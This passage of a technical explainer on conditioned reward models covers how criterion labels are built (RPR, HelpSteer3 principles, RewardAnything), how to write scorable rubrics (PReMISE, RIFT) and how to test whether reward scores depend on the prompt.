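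The RPR labels seem sound. In blind checks on 100 examples, people agreed with 97% of the criteria labels and 95% of the scenario labels. But Pitis and colleagues accepted that the pairs would be rather easy to judge once the criterion was known. The response on economics is full of words like "profitable" and "sales", so a model could get many such pairs right by matching words between the criterion and the response, though this is less useful with the scenarios. Reversal pairs make the criterion necessary, but they don't guarantee that the model interprets it well.

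The criterion under which bad responses should win is a harder test, because nothing like it appears in the RPR design. On Preference Bench, the fine-tuned model chose the original winner in 29.3% of comparisons, down from 50.5% before fine-tuning. If the model followed the criterion fully, the figure would be around 10%, because the model normally agrees with about 90% of the labels. On real users' preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the figure fell from 64.8% to 51.8%, close to the 50% expected from choosing at random.

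Training on reversals didn't damage the model's general judgement. Without any context, its accuracy on Reward Bench, a broad test of reward models, rose from 81.8% to 83.8%.

### Principles taken from written feedback

The criteria in SALMON and RPR come from people or models deciding in advance what a rater might care about. Wang and colleagues instead extracted criteria from comments that raters had already written. Their source was HelpSteer3-Feedback, an open dataset with 40,821 samples. Each sample has a prompt, two responses and up to three comments on each response, and more than 7,000 people wrote the comments. They converted the comments into labels in four steps:

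1. DeepSeek V3, an open language model, listed the principles behind each comment. For every principle, it quoted a supporting passage and then answered yes, no or partially. A comment that praises some corrected code but complains that it lacks inline comments gives "includes inline comments: no".
2. A program compared each quoted passage with the comment and removed the 2.2% of principles whose passage didn't plausibly come from it. Without the quotations, the model had often invented principles.
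3. The researchers removed "helpfulness", which made up 4.5% of the principles because every comment began by rating it. They also removed the 13.8% of answers that were "partially", since nobody could say how much that meant.
4. An embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings, looked for agreement. A principle survived only if each of the other raters had mentioned a similar one, such as "accuracy" beside "correctness".

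The last step was by far the strictest, reducing 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 counting the three raters' versions as one. Three volunteers then checked 126 examples, and their majority answer matched the extracted label in 88.9% of them.

The similarity threshold traded the amount of data against its quality. With the chosen threshold of 0.8, the scalar model scored 76.3% on JudgeBench. A looser threshold of 0.7 gave 95,000 labels, nearly three times as many, but the score fell to 72.3%. A stricter threshold of 0.9 gave 11,000 labels and a score of 73.7%. The filter probably also makes the labels less varied, because it removes any concern that only one rater mentioned.

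These labels apply to single responses, so the shortcut takes a different form. A response that is accurate but unclear gets "yes" for accuracy and "no" for clarity, so a model has to read the principle to predict both. But such contrasts are scarce. Comments that kept any principles kept 1.27 on average, so at most 27% of them can have two or more. The remaining responses have one label each, and a model can often predict that label from overall quality. This may help explain why the trained model beat one that never received the principle by only 2.1 points on PrincipleBench.

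A second shortcut is to ignore the response and predict the label from the principle alone, which works when raters nearly always answer "yes" for that principle. The harm is limited because a constant added to every score under one principle cancels when a developer compares two responses under it. Wang and colleagues tested the effect by discarding labels until each principle had equal numbers of yes and no. The model's score on RM-Bench fell from 83.6% to 81.5%, and its score on JudgeBench stayed the same. Balancing also removed about half the data, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of balancing the labels.

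Wang and colleagues also trained a generative version with GRPO, starting from Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model. The generative version writes out its reasoning about the principle before it answers yes or no. It scored higher than the scalar model on JudgeBench (81.4% against 76.3%) but lower on PrincipleBench (83.8% against 91.6%). Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning models have learned to concentrate on correctness and so give too little weight to principles such as clarity or avoiding repetition. The two versions also started from different language models, which could explain some of the gap.

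### RewardAnything: learning from ranked lists

Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles by hand, covering content, structure, tone, logic and style. They set 50 aside for their test, RABench, and used the other 150 for training, with prompts from a separate public dataset. For each pair of principle and prompt, they had several language models write responses meant to follow the principle.

Four language models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then each scored every response in a list from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the principle, and ranked the whole list. An algorithm combined their judgments by looking for the longest chain of responses in one judge's ranking that appeared in an order enough judges supported, for example three out of four.

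Suppose one judge ranks four responses A, B, C, D. Three judges agree that A is at least as good as B and that B is at least as good as D, but they disagree about C. The chain is A, B, D. The published algorithm puts C at the end, below D, even though it may belong in the middle. It also takes the final scores from the judge whose ranking supplied the chain, so the training labels are less of a consensus than their name suggests. Nobody checked them by hand.

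The result was about 4,000 lists, equivalent to 173,000 pairs. That is about 43 pairs per list, close to the 45 in a list of ten responses. During training, the principle, the prompt and all the responses had to fit within 2,048 tokens. Ten responses could therefore average at most about 200 tokens each, so the model was probably trained on few long responses.

#### A reward for the reward model

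Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on these lists with GRPO. The reward model here takes the role that the policy normally has, and its outputs are evaluations. For each list, it writes 20 different evaluations, each with some reasoning, a score for every response and a ranking. A program compares each evaluation with the consensus label and computes

reward = 0.85 × accuracy + 0.15 × format.

GRPO then makes evaluations with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The model learns from its own attempts without having to copy a reference evaluation word for word.

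The format part rewards written reasoning, valid and complete output, and scores that agree with the ranking. The accuracy part combines four measures. The first, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If the correct scores are 5 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, an evaluation that ranks B over A over C has one wrong pair out of three, so τ is 0.33. An evaluation that ranks A over C over B also gets 0.33, although swapping B and C is a much smaller mistake. The second measure therefore penalises each reversed pair according to the difference between its correct scores. The third gives partial credit for scores that are nearly right, and the fourth compares the spread of the scores with the spread of the correct scores.

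One printed example shows how far the trained model's scores can depart from ordinary preferences. The prompt is a request for the perfect strategy for stealing a PlayStation, and the principle calls for gentle teasing. The model gives a 1 to a serious refusal that lists legal alternatives, a 5 to a joking reply that ends by discouraging theft, and a 2 to a playful reply that lists tools and steps.

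### What the ablations show

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to find out how much that part contributes. Yu and colleagues measured the share of RABench pairs that each version ranked correctly:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| Without the format reward | 78.5% |
| Accuracy reward for exact matches only | 78.2% |
| Without reasoning when scoring | 73.9% |
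| Trained on pairs instead of lists | 73.2% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 71.3% |
| Without principles in training or scoring | 67.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO | 62.3% |

Training adds 10.6 points to a model that could already follow principles to some extent. Removing the principles lowers performance by 14.5 points. Because they were removed from both training and testing, the comparison can't separate the benefit of learning to follow principles from the benefit of having them in the input.

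The 67.4% is also high for a model that isn't shown the principle, compared with 51% on the RPR pairs. The likely reason is that the responses were written to follow the same principle by models of different strength. A stronger model tends to follow the principle better and to write a better response overall, so general quality predicts much of the ranking. The training lists were made in a similar way. Each combination of principle and prompt got its own responses, and nothing in the design ranks the same responses under a second principle that reverses their order. RewardAnything still learned to use its principles, but reversal pairs would have rewarded it more for doing so.

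Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the correct output, left it nine points worse than no training. According to Yu and colleagues, fine-tuning leads to memorising, while GRPO encourages generalisation. Another possible explanation is that the training examples contain scores and rankings but no written reasoning, so a model trained to copy them might stop reasoning before it scores. The full model lost eight points when the researchers turned its reasoning off. The experiment shows that this form of fine-tuning failed, but fine-tuning on good written reasoning might do better.

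The result for scoring without reasoning has a similar limit, because the model had learned to score after reasoning and was then tested without it. The drop in performance might be smaller for a model trained from the start to score directly, and Wang and colleagues' scalar model shows that direct scoring can work well.

All of these figures measure agreement with language models. The same four language models judged the training lists and the RABench lists, and people only checked whether the resulting test rankings were acceptable. If the judges all favour longer responses, for example, the reward model learns to do the same in training and scores higher on the test for doing so, even though RABench's principles and prompts were new to it. The ablations can show which version best reproduces the judges' rankings, but not whether it applies a principle as people would. Yu and colleagues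 also report only one figure per version, so small differences, such as the one between 78.2% and 78.5%, may be due to chance.

RM-Bench offers some independent evidence, because its labels depend on whether a response is correct, not on the four judges. When the input included a principle that put accuracy above style, the unweighted average across the four subject areas was 71.3% for the untrained model and 83.1% for RewardAnything. (Yu and colleagues reported 86.4% for RewardAnything, but Wang and colleagues found that this figure weighted the areas by size, which isn't how the benchmark defines its score.) The training therefore improved more than agreement with the judges, at least for the one criterion tested, correctness.

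On PrincipleBench, where people supplied the labels, RewardAnything scored only 73.5%, while the model that received no principle scored 89.5%. The comparison puts RewardAnything at a disadvantage because it has 8 billion parameters and the other model has 70 billion. RewardAnything also had to choose correctly with the two responses in both orders, a requirement that doesn't affect a model that scores one response at a time. Order affected its accuracy on JudgeBench, where it picked the better response 77.1% of the time when that response came first and 65.1% when it came second.

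### Training the reasoning itself

The form of written reasoning may also be worth training. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Mix-GRM, a generative reward model that reasons in two ways. For each comparison, it writes its own principles rather than receiving a stated criterion, judges the responses by them and then gives a verdict.

To prepare the training data for Mix-GRM, a language model splits existing judgements into units, each with a principle, a judgement and a verdict on that principle. For questions of taste, the researchers merge units from several judgements into one that covers many principles, which they call breadth. For questions with a correct answer, a model solves the problem, then uses its solution to rewrite the judgements on up to three principles, which they call depth. The researchers train Mix-GRM on 9,000 of these examples with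 supervised fine-tuning, then on 21,000 ordinary preference labels with GRPO, whose reward depends only on the verdict.

Training on breadth improved accuracy on questions of taste but reduced it on questions with a correct answer, and training on depth did the opposite. The model fine-tuned on breadth alone scored 69.3% on questions of taste and 70.2% on questions with a correct answer, compared with 68.2% and 72.2% for a model trained on unstructured reasoning. Fine-tuning on depth alone gave 65.9% and 72.8%. The mixture reached 70.0% and 73.5%, and GRPO raised these to 72.6% and 78.7%.

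The results suggest that a conditioned model might reason better if it fitted its reasoning to the criterion. A criterion such as "accuracy" may call for working out the answer first, while one that combines warmth, clarity and tact may call for assessing each quality in turn. These tests don't show whether Mix-GRM would follow a user's criterion, because each pair has one fixed winner. The pairs used for GRPO did too, so that training rewards the model for finding principles that predict the raters' choice, which is a different skill from following a principle that goes against it.

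The same comparison includes RubricRM-8B, which is closer to a conditioned model because one language model writes a rubric and another judges by it. It averaged 74.7% over five benchmarks, against 79.4% for Mix-GRM. The two models were trained on different data, so the gap is weak evidence about whether a separate rubric helps.

### Choosing labels and criteria

Someone building a conditioned reward model has to decide where the labels come from, how varied the criteria should be, and what to keep out of training. The five datasets differ on all of this:

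| Dataset | Source of labels | Criteria | Opposite labels for the same responses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaese and colleagues | People | Written rules | Possible, if people judge several rules |
| Sun and colleagues | The initial policy | A list of principles and their negatives | Yes, through negation |
| Pitis and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Two per prompt | Always |
| Wang and colleagues | People's comments, converted by a language model | 1,414 principles | For about a quarter of responses at most |
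| Yu and colleagues | Four language models | 150 principles | Not by design |

Labels from language models are cheap enough to cover thousands of criteria and make reversal pairs easy to produce. But the reward model inherits the labelling model's misreadings of a criterion, and using several judges removes only the mistakes they don't share. Human comments avoid some of these errors but cover only what raters happened to mention. A reasonable compromise is to train mostly on synthetic labels and have people check them, especially where the judges disagree. Yu and colleagues' algorithm ranks those cases last, but leaving them out would be safer.

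No experiment here varies only the number of criteria, so the right amount of variety is unknown. The datasets range from about 27 lists per principle in RewardAnything and 23 labels per principle in Wang and colleagues' data to a single pair per criterion in RPR. Variety in wording may matter less than conflict between the criteria. A builder can check for conflict before training by running an existing prompt-only model on the planned data. Accuracy near 50%, as on the RPR pairs, means that the labels depend on the criterion, whereas the model could learn nearly all the labels without it if accuracy is near 90%, as on Preference Bench.

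The test criteria need to differ from the training criteria in more than wording. The robot model handled rephrased goals well but failed on closing a drawer. Yu and colleagues held out 50 principles, but these came from the same five categories and group of writers as the other 150. Holding out a whole category, such as tone, would be a stricter test of whether the model can follow a new kind of criterion.

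The test labels should also come from a different source than the training labels, preferably from people. This needn't be expensive, because 400 independent reversal pairs are enough to detect differences as large as the 10.6 points that training added to RewardAnything. With that many pairs and an accuracy around 80%, the standard error is two percentage points.

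## Writing a criterion that can be scored reliably

A reward model that has learned to follow criteria will also follow a badly written one. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that accepts returns of electronics within 30 days. A judge given the criterion "helpful, factual, and clear" may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises the customer 60 days, because the reply looks helpful and clear and the criterion doesn't specify what the judge should check the 60 days against.

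### Five checks on a criterion

Roy and colleagues check every criterion in a rubric for five properties:

- **Atomicity:** it measures a single behaviour.
- **Internal consistency:** its scoring conditions don't contradict each other.
- **Observability:** a judge can assess it from the prompt, the response and any other material in the input.
- **Operationalizability:** the conditions for high and low scores are concrete enough to apply.
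- **Unambiguous scope:** it is clear when the criterion applies and what counts as a violation.

Three language models vote on whether the criterion passes each check, and the majority decides. A rubric's structural score is the average number of checks, out of five, that its criteria pass.

"Helpful, factual, and clear" is not atomic because it combines three qualities. If a reply is helpful and clear but false, one judge may give it 7 out of 10 for having two of the three, and another may give it 0 because a false reply is worthless. They disagree about the criterion, even if they interpret the reply the same way. Observability depends on the input as well as the wording. If the shop's policy isn't in the input, a judge can't catch the 60-day error under any criterion.

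### Rewriting a vague criterion

Suppose a customer of this shop bought headphones five weeks ago and wants to know whether she can return them. The vague criterion becomes scorable in five steps:

1. Separate the behaviours. "Helpful", "factual" and "clear" become three criteria. The remaining steps deal with "The response is factual."
2. Make it observable. The developer adds the return policy to the input, and the criterion becomes "The response's statements about returns agree with the policy."
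3. Describe the scores. A response gets 2 if the policy supports all its statements about returns, 1 if the policy doesn't cover one of them, and 0 if the policy contradicts one.
4. Set the scope. "Thank you for contacting us!" contains no false statement about returns, so it would get 2. The criterion should apply only when the customer asks about returns, and a response that ignores the question should get 0.
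5. Set the priority. A reply can be clear and wrong, so clarity should count only between replies that are equally accurate.

The result looks like this:

```
Applies when:  The customer asks about returns.
Compare with:  The shop's return policy, included in the input.
Score 2:       The response makes at least one statement about
               returns, and the policy supports all of them.
Score 1:       The policy contradicts none of the statements but
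               doesn't cover at least one of them.
Score 0:       The policy contradicts at least one statement, or
               the response makes no statement about returns.
Priority:      Compare clarity only between responses with the
               same score on this criterion.
```

The reply that promises 60 days now gets 0, and one explaining that the 30 days have passed gets 2. A reply that adds "but our branches often make exceptions" gets 1 if the policy doesn't mention exceptions.

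"We accept returns of some products" would still score 2 under the new criterion, although it doesn't help the customer. The criterion for helpfulness has to rule this out, for example by requiring a direct answer about the headphones. Narrow criteria are easier to score, but the rubric then needs enough of them to cover everything that matters.

### Nine ways a rubric can fail

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, present a list of such faults called RIFT, the Rubric Failure Taxonomy. Experts criticised 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by language models, over four rounds. They revised the list after each round and stopped when new rubrics no longer revealed new kinds of failure. The examples below are adapted from theirs:

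| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed", with no explanation of either term |
| Ungrounded verification | "Totals are correct" for 30 invoices, without the correct totals |
| Non-atomic | Ten points for a summary that is clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging |
| Missing criteria | The prompt is for a 200-word email with a subject line, and the rubric covers only tone and grammar |
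| Rigid | Code that reads a CSV file must use one particular library, although the prompt allows any |
| Redundant | Separate points for "clear writing", "clarity of prose" and "easy to understand" |
| Hackable | Points for ten pros and ten cons, with no check that they are relevant |
| Misaligned | A haiku about winter must include five academic citations |
| Miscalibrated weighting | The correct filename earns more points than the decision that a memo is supposed to recommend |

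The first three reduce reliability, because two judges can apply the same criterion differently. The other six reduce validity, which is how well the score measures what the developer wants to measure. For example, judges could apply the citation criterion to a haiku consistently without the score measuring how good the haiku is.

To see whether a program could detect these faults, Aich and colleagues took 60 rubrics written by experts and deliberately damaged them. They left weighting for a separate test and applied each of the other eight faults to half the criteria in every rubric, which gave 480 damaged versions. They then calculated 17 measures of quality for each version. One was the content validity ratio, an old statistic from personnel testing. A panel of N experts votes on whether a criterion is essential, and if n of them vote yes, the ratio is

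(n − N/2) / (N/2).

The experts were five personas played by GPT-5.5. The ratio is 0.6 when four of them vote yes and −0.6 when only one does. Hackability lowered the ratio more than any other fault, probably because a criterion that counts headings or keywords rarely looks essential to a task.

A simple classifier using the 17 measures identified the fault in 75.0% of the damaged rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8, given each rubric with its task and asked to name the fault or answer "none", was right 56.7% of the time. The comparison favours the classifier, because its input was the change in each measure from the undamaged original, which Claude never saw. A developer who has just written a rubric has no faultless version to compare it with either. Claude recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound and missed all 60 cases of ungrounded verification. A language model asked to find the fault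 in a rubric is therefore likely to name one even if the rubric is sound.

### Stating which aim comes first

The priority line in the return-policy criterion settles conflicts between accuracy and clarity. Yu and colleagues tested how such priorities affect RewardAnything by writing five principles that prioritize length and accuracy differently. They used the hard part of RM-Bench, which pairs a correct, concise response with an incorrect one that is more detailed and better formatted.

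RewardAnything picked the correct response 82.5% of the time when the principle made correctness the only consideration, and 81.6% when correctness came first and length only broke ties. Its accuracy was notably lower when the principle made the two equally important. But that principle gives a judge no clear reason to choose the correct response, since each response has one of the two qualities. It also describes the worst responses as "short and concise", which counts against the correct response because it is the shorter one. RewardAnything may therefore have scored lower because it followed the principle well.

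Three more principles varied in clarity. The first, "Good responses are preferred," was vague. The second listed two aims, accuracy and detail, without relating them. The third ranked correctness, detail and formatting in that order, and added that a correct, concise response always beats an incorrect, detailed one. The third worked best and the second worst. Yu and colleagues conclude that a bare list of aims leaves the model to balance them, which can be harder than following one general instruction.

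But the wordings also differ in content. "Detailed" describes the incorrect response in these comparisons, so the second principle partly favours the wrong answer. The third states the exact rule the benchmark uses to pick the winner. A fairer test would express the same priorities as both loose prose and structured rules, with several paraphrases of each, since rewording alone can change scores. The experiment shows that a developer can change the ranking by stating which aim takes priority when they conflict, but it is much weaker evidence that structure helps when the priorities stay the same.

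### Detailed levels or an official answer

The return-policy criterion has two parts that could help a judge, the policy itself and the rules for scoring a response against it. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) tested two similar parts in exam grading: the official answer and the criteria with their score levels.

The exam had 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations in eight subjects, including mathematics, geography and Chinese. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the official answers and scoring rules from the published documents. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, then answered the questions at low, medium and high reasoning effort. These six configurations also served as the judges. Each judge graded eight answer sheets three times, including an empty sheet and a sheet of official answers, for a total of 3,456 verdicts on individual questions.

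Lin measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_judges + V_rest).

V_answers is the variance between answers, V_judges is the variance from some judges being stricter overall, and V_rest is all other variance, such as one judge being unusually harsh on one answer. An ICC of 1 means the judges are interchangeable, while an ICC of 0 means the score depends only on who graded the answer and on chance.

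With the full rubrics, the ICC was 0.922, and the choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variance in scores. Raising Luna's reasoning effort from low to high improved its own answers from 0.790 to 0.934 of full marks, but changing a judge's effort changed the marks it gave by at most 0.006. Stronger judges didn't help either. The two most expensive configurations agreed less with each other (ICC 0.813) than the two cheapest did (0.913).

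To find out which part of the rubric made this possible, Lin took the twelve questions with the most detailed scoring rules and had the six judges grade the same answers again, with parts of the rubric removed:

| What the judges received | ICC | Rise in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 0.880 | – |
| Official answer, no criteria or levels | 0.888 | 0.016 |
| Neither | 0.628 | 0.074 |

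Removing the criteria and levels did not measurably change the ICC. Removing the official answer as well reduced the ICC sharply and raised the judges' scores by 0.074, or nearly two marks on a 25-mark question.

Without the official answer, a judge has to solve the question before it can grade the response. The judges separated good answers from bad ones as well as before on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could solve themselves. On questions that they could check only against the official answer, the spread between the answers' scores fell to about a third. Judges with higher reasoning effort stayed closer to the marks given with the full rubric, so the judge's ability mattered again.

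Lin concludes that the official answer accounts for nearly all of the effect. The design doesn't fully support this, because no judge received the criteria without the official answer. Detailed criteria often contain much of the same information as the answer, so either might have been enough alone. Three of the twelve questions also had no official answer, so the second and third conditions were the same for those questions.

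The study is also limited in other ways. It has a single author, the judges graded the reduced rubrics only once, and no human examiner marked any of the answers. Everything was in Traditional Chinese. The best set of answers scored close to full marks, so there is little evidence on whether the judges could tell a good answer from a very good one.

Exams also differ from most of the requests that reward models score. A condolence letter, for example, has no official answer, so its score has to rest on the criteria. The essays were the closest thing to this in the experiment, and the criteria didn't help the judges distinguish between them. Even with a 26-level rubric, the six essays on a question scored within 0.04 of each other. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may be unable to tell good prose from better prose, and only human markers could settle which.

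### Agreement and validity

Agreement between judges is easy to measure, but it can be a misleading sign that a criterion works. The six questions in Lin's main experiment that had no published scoring rules show why. Most of them were writing tasks.

| Scoring rules | Gap between highest and lowest judge | Spread of answers' scores | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.080 | 0.043 | 0.466 |
| One criterion, three or more levels | 0.092 | 0.221 | 0.953 |
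| Two or more criteria | 0.085 | 0.233 | 0.944 |

The judges disagreed about as much in all three groups (second column). But on the questions without rules, they gave every answer much the same mark, so this disagreement was large compared with the differences between answers. Suppose disagreement adds a variance of 0.0025 in each group. If the answers' scores have a standard deviation of 0.221, the ICC is 0.0488 / (0.0488 + 0.0025) = 0.95, but with a standard deviation of 0.043, it falls to 0.0018 / (0.0018 + 0.0025) = 0.42.

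If two judges give every response 0.85, they agree perfectly, but their scores don't show which response is better. Repeating the grading doesn't reveal the problem, since the judges' scores on such questions were also the most stable across repeats. A developer should therefore check how much a criterion's scores differ between responses, as well as how closely the judges agree on each one.

A high ICC rules out this problem but not errors that the judges share. If every judge scored "depth of analysis" by counting words, the ICC would be 1, but the score would measure length. Lin partly addressed this with the two constructed sheets. The empty sheet got zero every time, and the official answers averaged 0.990 of full marks. This shows that the judges could recognise the extremes, but most responses lie between them.

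Lin also looked for a preference for long answers. Within a question, longer answers usually scored higher, but Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's and had almost the same average score. Lin's explanation is that an answer that covers more of the rubric tends to be both longer and better. That is plausible, but the averages would be the same if Luna's answers were slightly better and Sonnet's gained marks for length.

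People's preferences are one outside standard for validity. Roy and colleagues compared rubrics from their own method with rubrics from five others: AgentEval, Inverse CAI, AutoRule, CritiQ and Auto-Rubric. They measured agreement between judges with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. They also measured how often a judge using the rubric picked the response that people had preferred:

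| Rubrics | Design checks passed, out of 5 | Agreement (α) | Matches people's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.58 | 68.2% |
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.56 | 67.5% |
| PReMISE, first version | 4.21 | 0.53 | 65.0% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.51 | 68.2% |
| PReMISE, after selection | 3.83 | 0.50 | 68.6% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.36 | 68.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.32 | 68.7% |

The rubrics with the least agreement matched people's choices best, by a small margin, and AutoRule did nearly as well despite failing more than half of the design checks. So neither agreement nor good design can replace a test against human judgement. The table doesn't show that either is harmful, because the differences in the last column are small and the rubrics range from about three criteria to 26.

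The two PReMISE rows suggest why. The first version favoured criteria that often distinguished between the two responses in a pair, such as brevity. One response is usually shorter, but people prefer the shorter one only about half the time. Judges can score such a criterion reliably, but the scores don't help predict which response people prefer. The researchers then kept only the criteria on which the preferred response usually scored higher. The new set matched people's choices more often, although its criteria passed fewer design checks and produced slightly less agreement. With a smaller judge, Qwen3-32B, even the improved rubrics did worse than no rubric.

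### Fixed criteria and criteria written for each prompt

All of these rubrics use the same fixed criteria for many prompts, so a developer can test a criterion on hundreds of responses, rewrite it and test it again. It is hard to find criteria that are both specific and widely applicable. Roy and colleagues found that, on average, 82% of AgentEval's few, general criteria applied to a given UltraFeedback prompt. The figure was 58% for PReMISE's first version and 3% for Auto-Rubric's 20 criteria, which means that fewer than one of Auto-Rubric's criteria applied to a typical prompt.

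The alternative is to have a language model write new criteria for each prompt. One approach turns the instructions in the prompt into a checklist, as in WildChecklists, a dataset from 2025. If the user asks for valid JSON with a name and an age, the checklist can cover whether the output is valid JSON, whether it has exactly those two keys, and whether the age is an integer. These criteria are atomic and observable, and they fit the prompt far better than a general criterion such as "follows instructions". But a checklist built from the instructions can miss unstated expectations, such as tact in a condolence letter.

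The criteria in OpenRubrics, another collection of generated rubrics, come from a language model that compares a preferred response with a rejected one. Given two condolence letters, the model can identify that the preferred one names the person who died, even though the prompt didn't require it. The developer can then discard any rubric if a judge using it doesn't pick the preferred response. This filter removes many bad criteria, but it leaves in those that give the right result for the wrong reason. For example, "has at least three paragraphs" would pass if the preferred letter happened to be longer.

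The harm from a bad generated criterion depends on which responses satisfy it. Suppose a model writes four equally weighted criteria for a haiku about winter: it has the right number of syllables, is about winter, contains a concrete image, and mentions snow. The last is rigid, since the prompt doesn't require snow. A good haiku about frost on a bare branch meets the first three and scores 0.75. A dull one that mentions snow but has no concrete image also scores 0.75, because the snow criterion cancels the good haiku's 0.25 lead on the other three. Without the bad criterion, their scores would be 1 and 0.67. More generally, if m of K equally weighted pass-or-fail criteria are bad, they can shift the gap between two responses' scores by up to m/K in either direction.

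An absurd criterion may do less damage than a plausible one. If the fourth criterion required academic citations, both haikus would fail it and the good one would still rank higher. The snow criterion is worse because it looks reasonable and some responses meet it by chance.

A bad fixed criterion affects every prompt it applies to, which gives the developer many chances to notice it, whereas a bad generated criterion affects a single prompt and probably nobody will read it. Errors in generated criteria may partly cancel out over thousands of prompts, unless the generator repeats the same mistake, for example by rewarding length whenever it fails to produce a better criterion. Aich and colleagues cite research that found differences between model-written and human-written rubrics. They also warn against choosing generated rubrics by the average relevance of their criteria. When they merged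 separate criteria into one, average relevance rose because a merged criterion covers more of the task, but the rubric became harder to score consistently.

Lin's results support using a strong model to write each rubric once and cheaper models to apply it. But GPT-5.6 Sol only had to extract standards that examiners had already published, which is easier than inventing them. In the test described earlier, judges gained more from filtered principles than from ones they wrote themselves, so writing a criterion seems harder for models than applying it.

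A developer can combine the two approaches by using fixed criteria for requirements that hold across a product, such as agreement with the return policy, and generated criteria for requirements that a particular prompt adds. Generated criteria are safest when they restate explicit instructions, because a person or a second model can check each one against the prompt. When they go beyond the instructions, people should review at least a sample, focusing on criteria that change which response wins.

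## Testing whether the score depends on the prompt

The return-policy criterion applies only when the customer asks about returns, so a judge has to check the customer's message before applying the criterion. Reward models receive that message as part of the prompt, but training may not teach them to use it.

### How a model can learn to ignore the prompt

In a preference dataset, both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and different examples usually contain different responses. The Bradley-Terry loss falls whenever the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's, whatever feature of the text causes the rise. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that a model can therefore reduce its loss by judging the responses alone. For example, if the longer response wins in 80% of pairs, a model that measures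 only length can lower its average loss from 0.693 to 0.500 by scoring the longer response 1.39 higher.

Mao and colleagues found signs of this in QRM-Llama3-8B, a scalar reward model. They took response pairs from two of its training datasets, replaced each prompt with others drawn at random from the same dataset, and recalculated the gap between the two responses' scores. The gaps stayed centred on their original values, even though the responses no longer fitted the prompts.

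### Four ways to change the prompt

A developer can test for this problem by keeping the responses fixed and changing the prompt. Suppose response A is "Ten minutes." and response B is the three-paragraph explanation of boiling eggs. Here are invented scores from two reward models, with A's score first:

| Prompt | Better response | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "I'm at the stove. How long do I boil an egg?" | A | 3.0, 1.0 | 3.0, 1.0 |
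| Deleted | Unclear | 1.2, 1.0 | 2.9, 1.0 |
| Unrelated: "Which countries border Chile?" | Neither | −2.0, −2.1 | 2.8, 1.0 |
| Reversing: "Teach me how to boil eggs properly." | B | 0.5, 2.5 | 2.9, 1.1 |
| Paraphrase: "The egg is in the pan. How many minutes?" | A | 2.9, 1.0 | 3.0, 1.0 |

Both models give A a lead of 1.9 on the original prompt. When the developer deletes the prompt, the lead almost disappears in Model 1 but stays at 1.9 in Model 2, so Model 2 was hardly using the prompt. A stable lead isn't always a fault, though. One response may be better under nearly any prompt, for example if the other is gibberish, and a long response may repeat enough of the request for a model to infer the prompt.

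Neither response helps with the unrelated prompt, so A's lead should shrink. Model 1 also gives both responses much lower scores. This drop would be useful, but ordinary Bradley-Terry training doesn't teach it, because the loss only compares responses to the same prompt.

The reversing prompt is the most informative test because it has a definite right answer that differs from the original prompt's. With this prompt, Model 1 changes its ranking but Model 2 doesn't.

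Paraphrasing the prompt should not change the score. Model 2 does slightly better than Model 1 on this test because it ignores the prompt, so rewording can't affect its scores. Stable scores under paraphrase are therefore a good sign only if the model also passes the reversing test. All four tests keep the criterion fixed, and changing it requires separate tests.

### Deleting the question from maths problems

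*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports deletion and swap tests on four reward models for mathematics. Developers train such models on solutions labelled correct or incorrect, rather than on pairs, to estimate the probability that a worked solution is correct. Two of the four are Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two are 8-billion-parameter models based on Llama 3.1. One of the Llama models judges the solution as a whole. The other three models score it step by step, and the last step's score is used as the solution's score.

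The researchers first collected 32 solutions per question and measured how much the smaller Skywork model's scores changed when they altered its input. Deleting the question generally changed the scores least. Pairing the solution with a different question changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones had the largest effect, especially on GSM8K's school-level word problems.

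They then tested whether the reward models could still select good solutions. A policy wrote eight solutions to each question, and the reward model picked one. These are the average accuracies over four maths benchmarks:

| Reward model | Policy alone | Correct question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 65.2% |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4% | 66.7% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
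| Llama 8B, whole solution | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 8B, step by step | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Without the question, the reward models still improved the policy about 60% to 90% as much as they had with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models mainly check whether a solution is coherent, and that the role of understanding the problem "is overstated".

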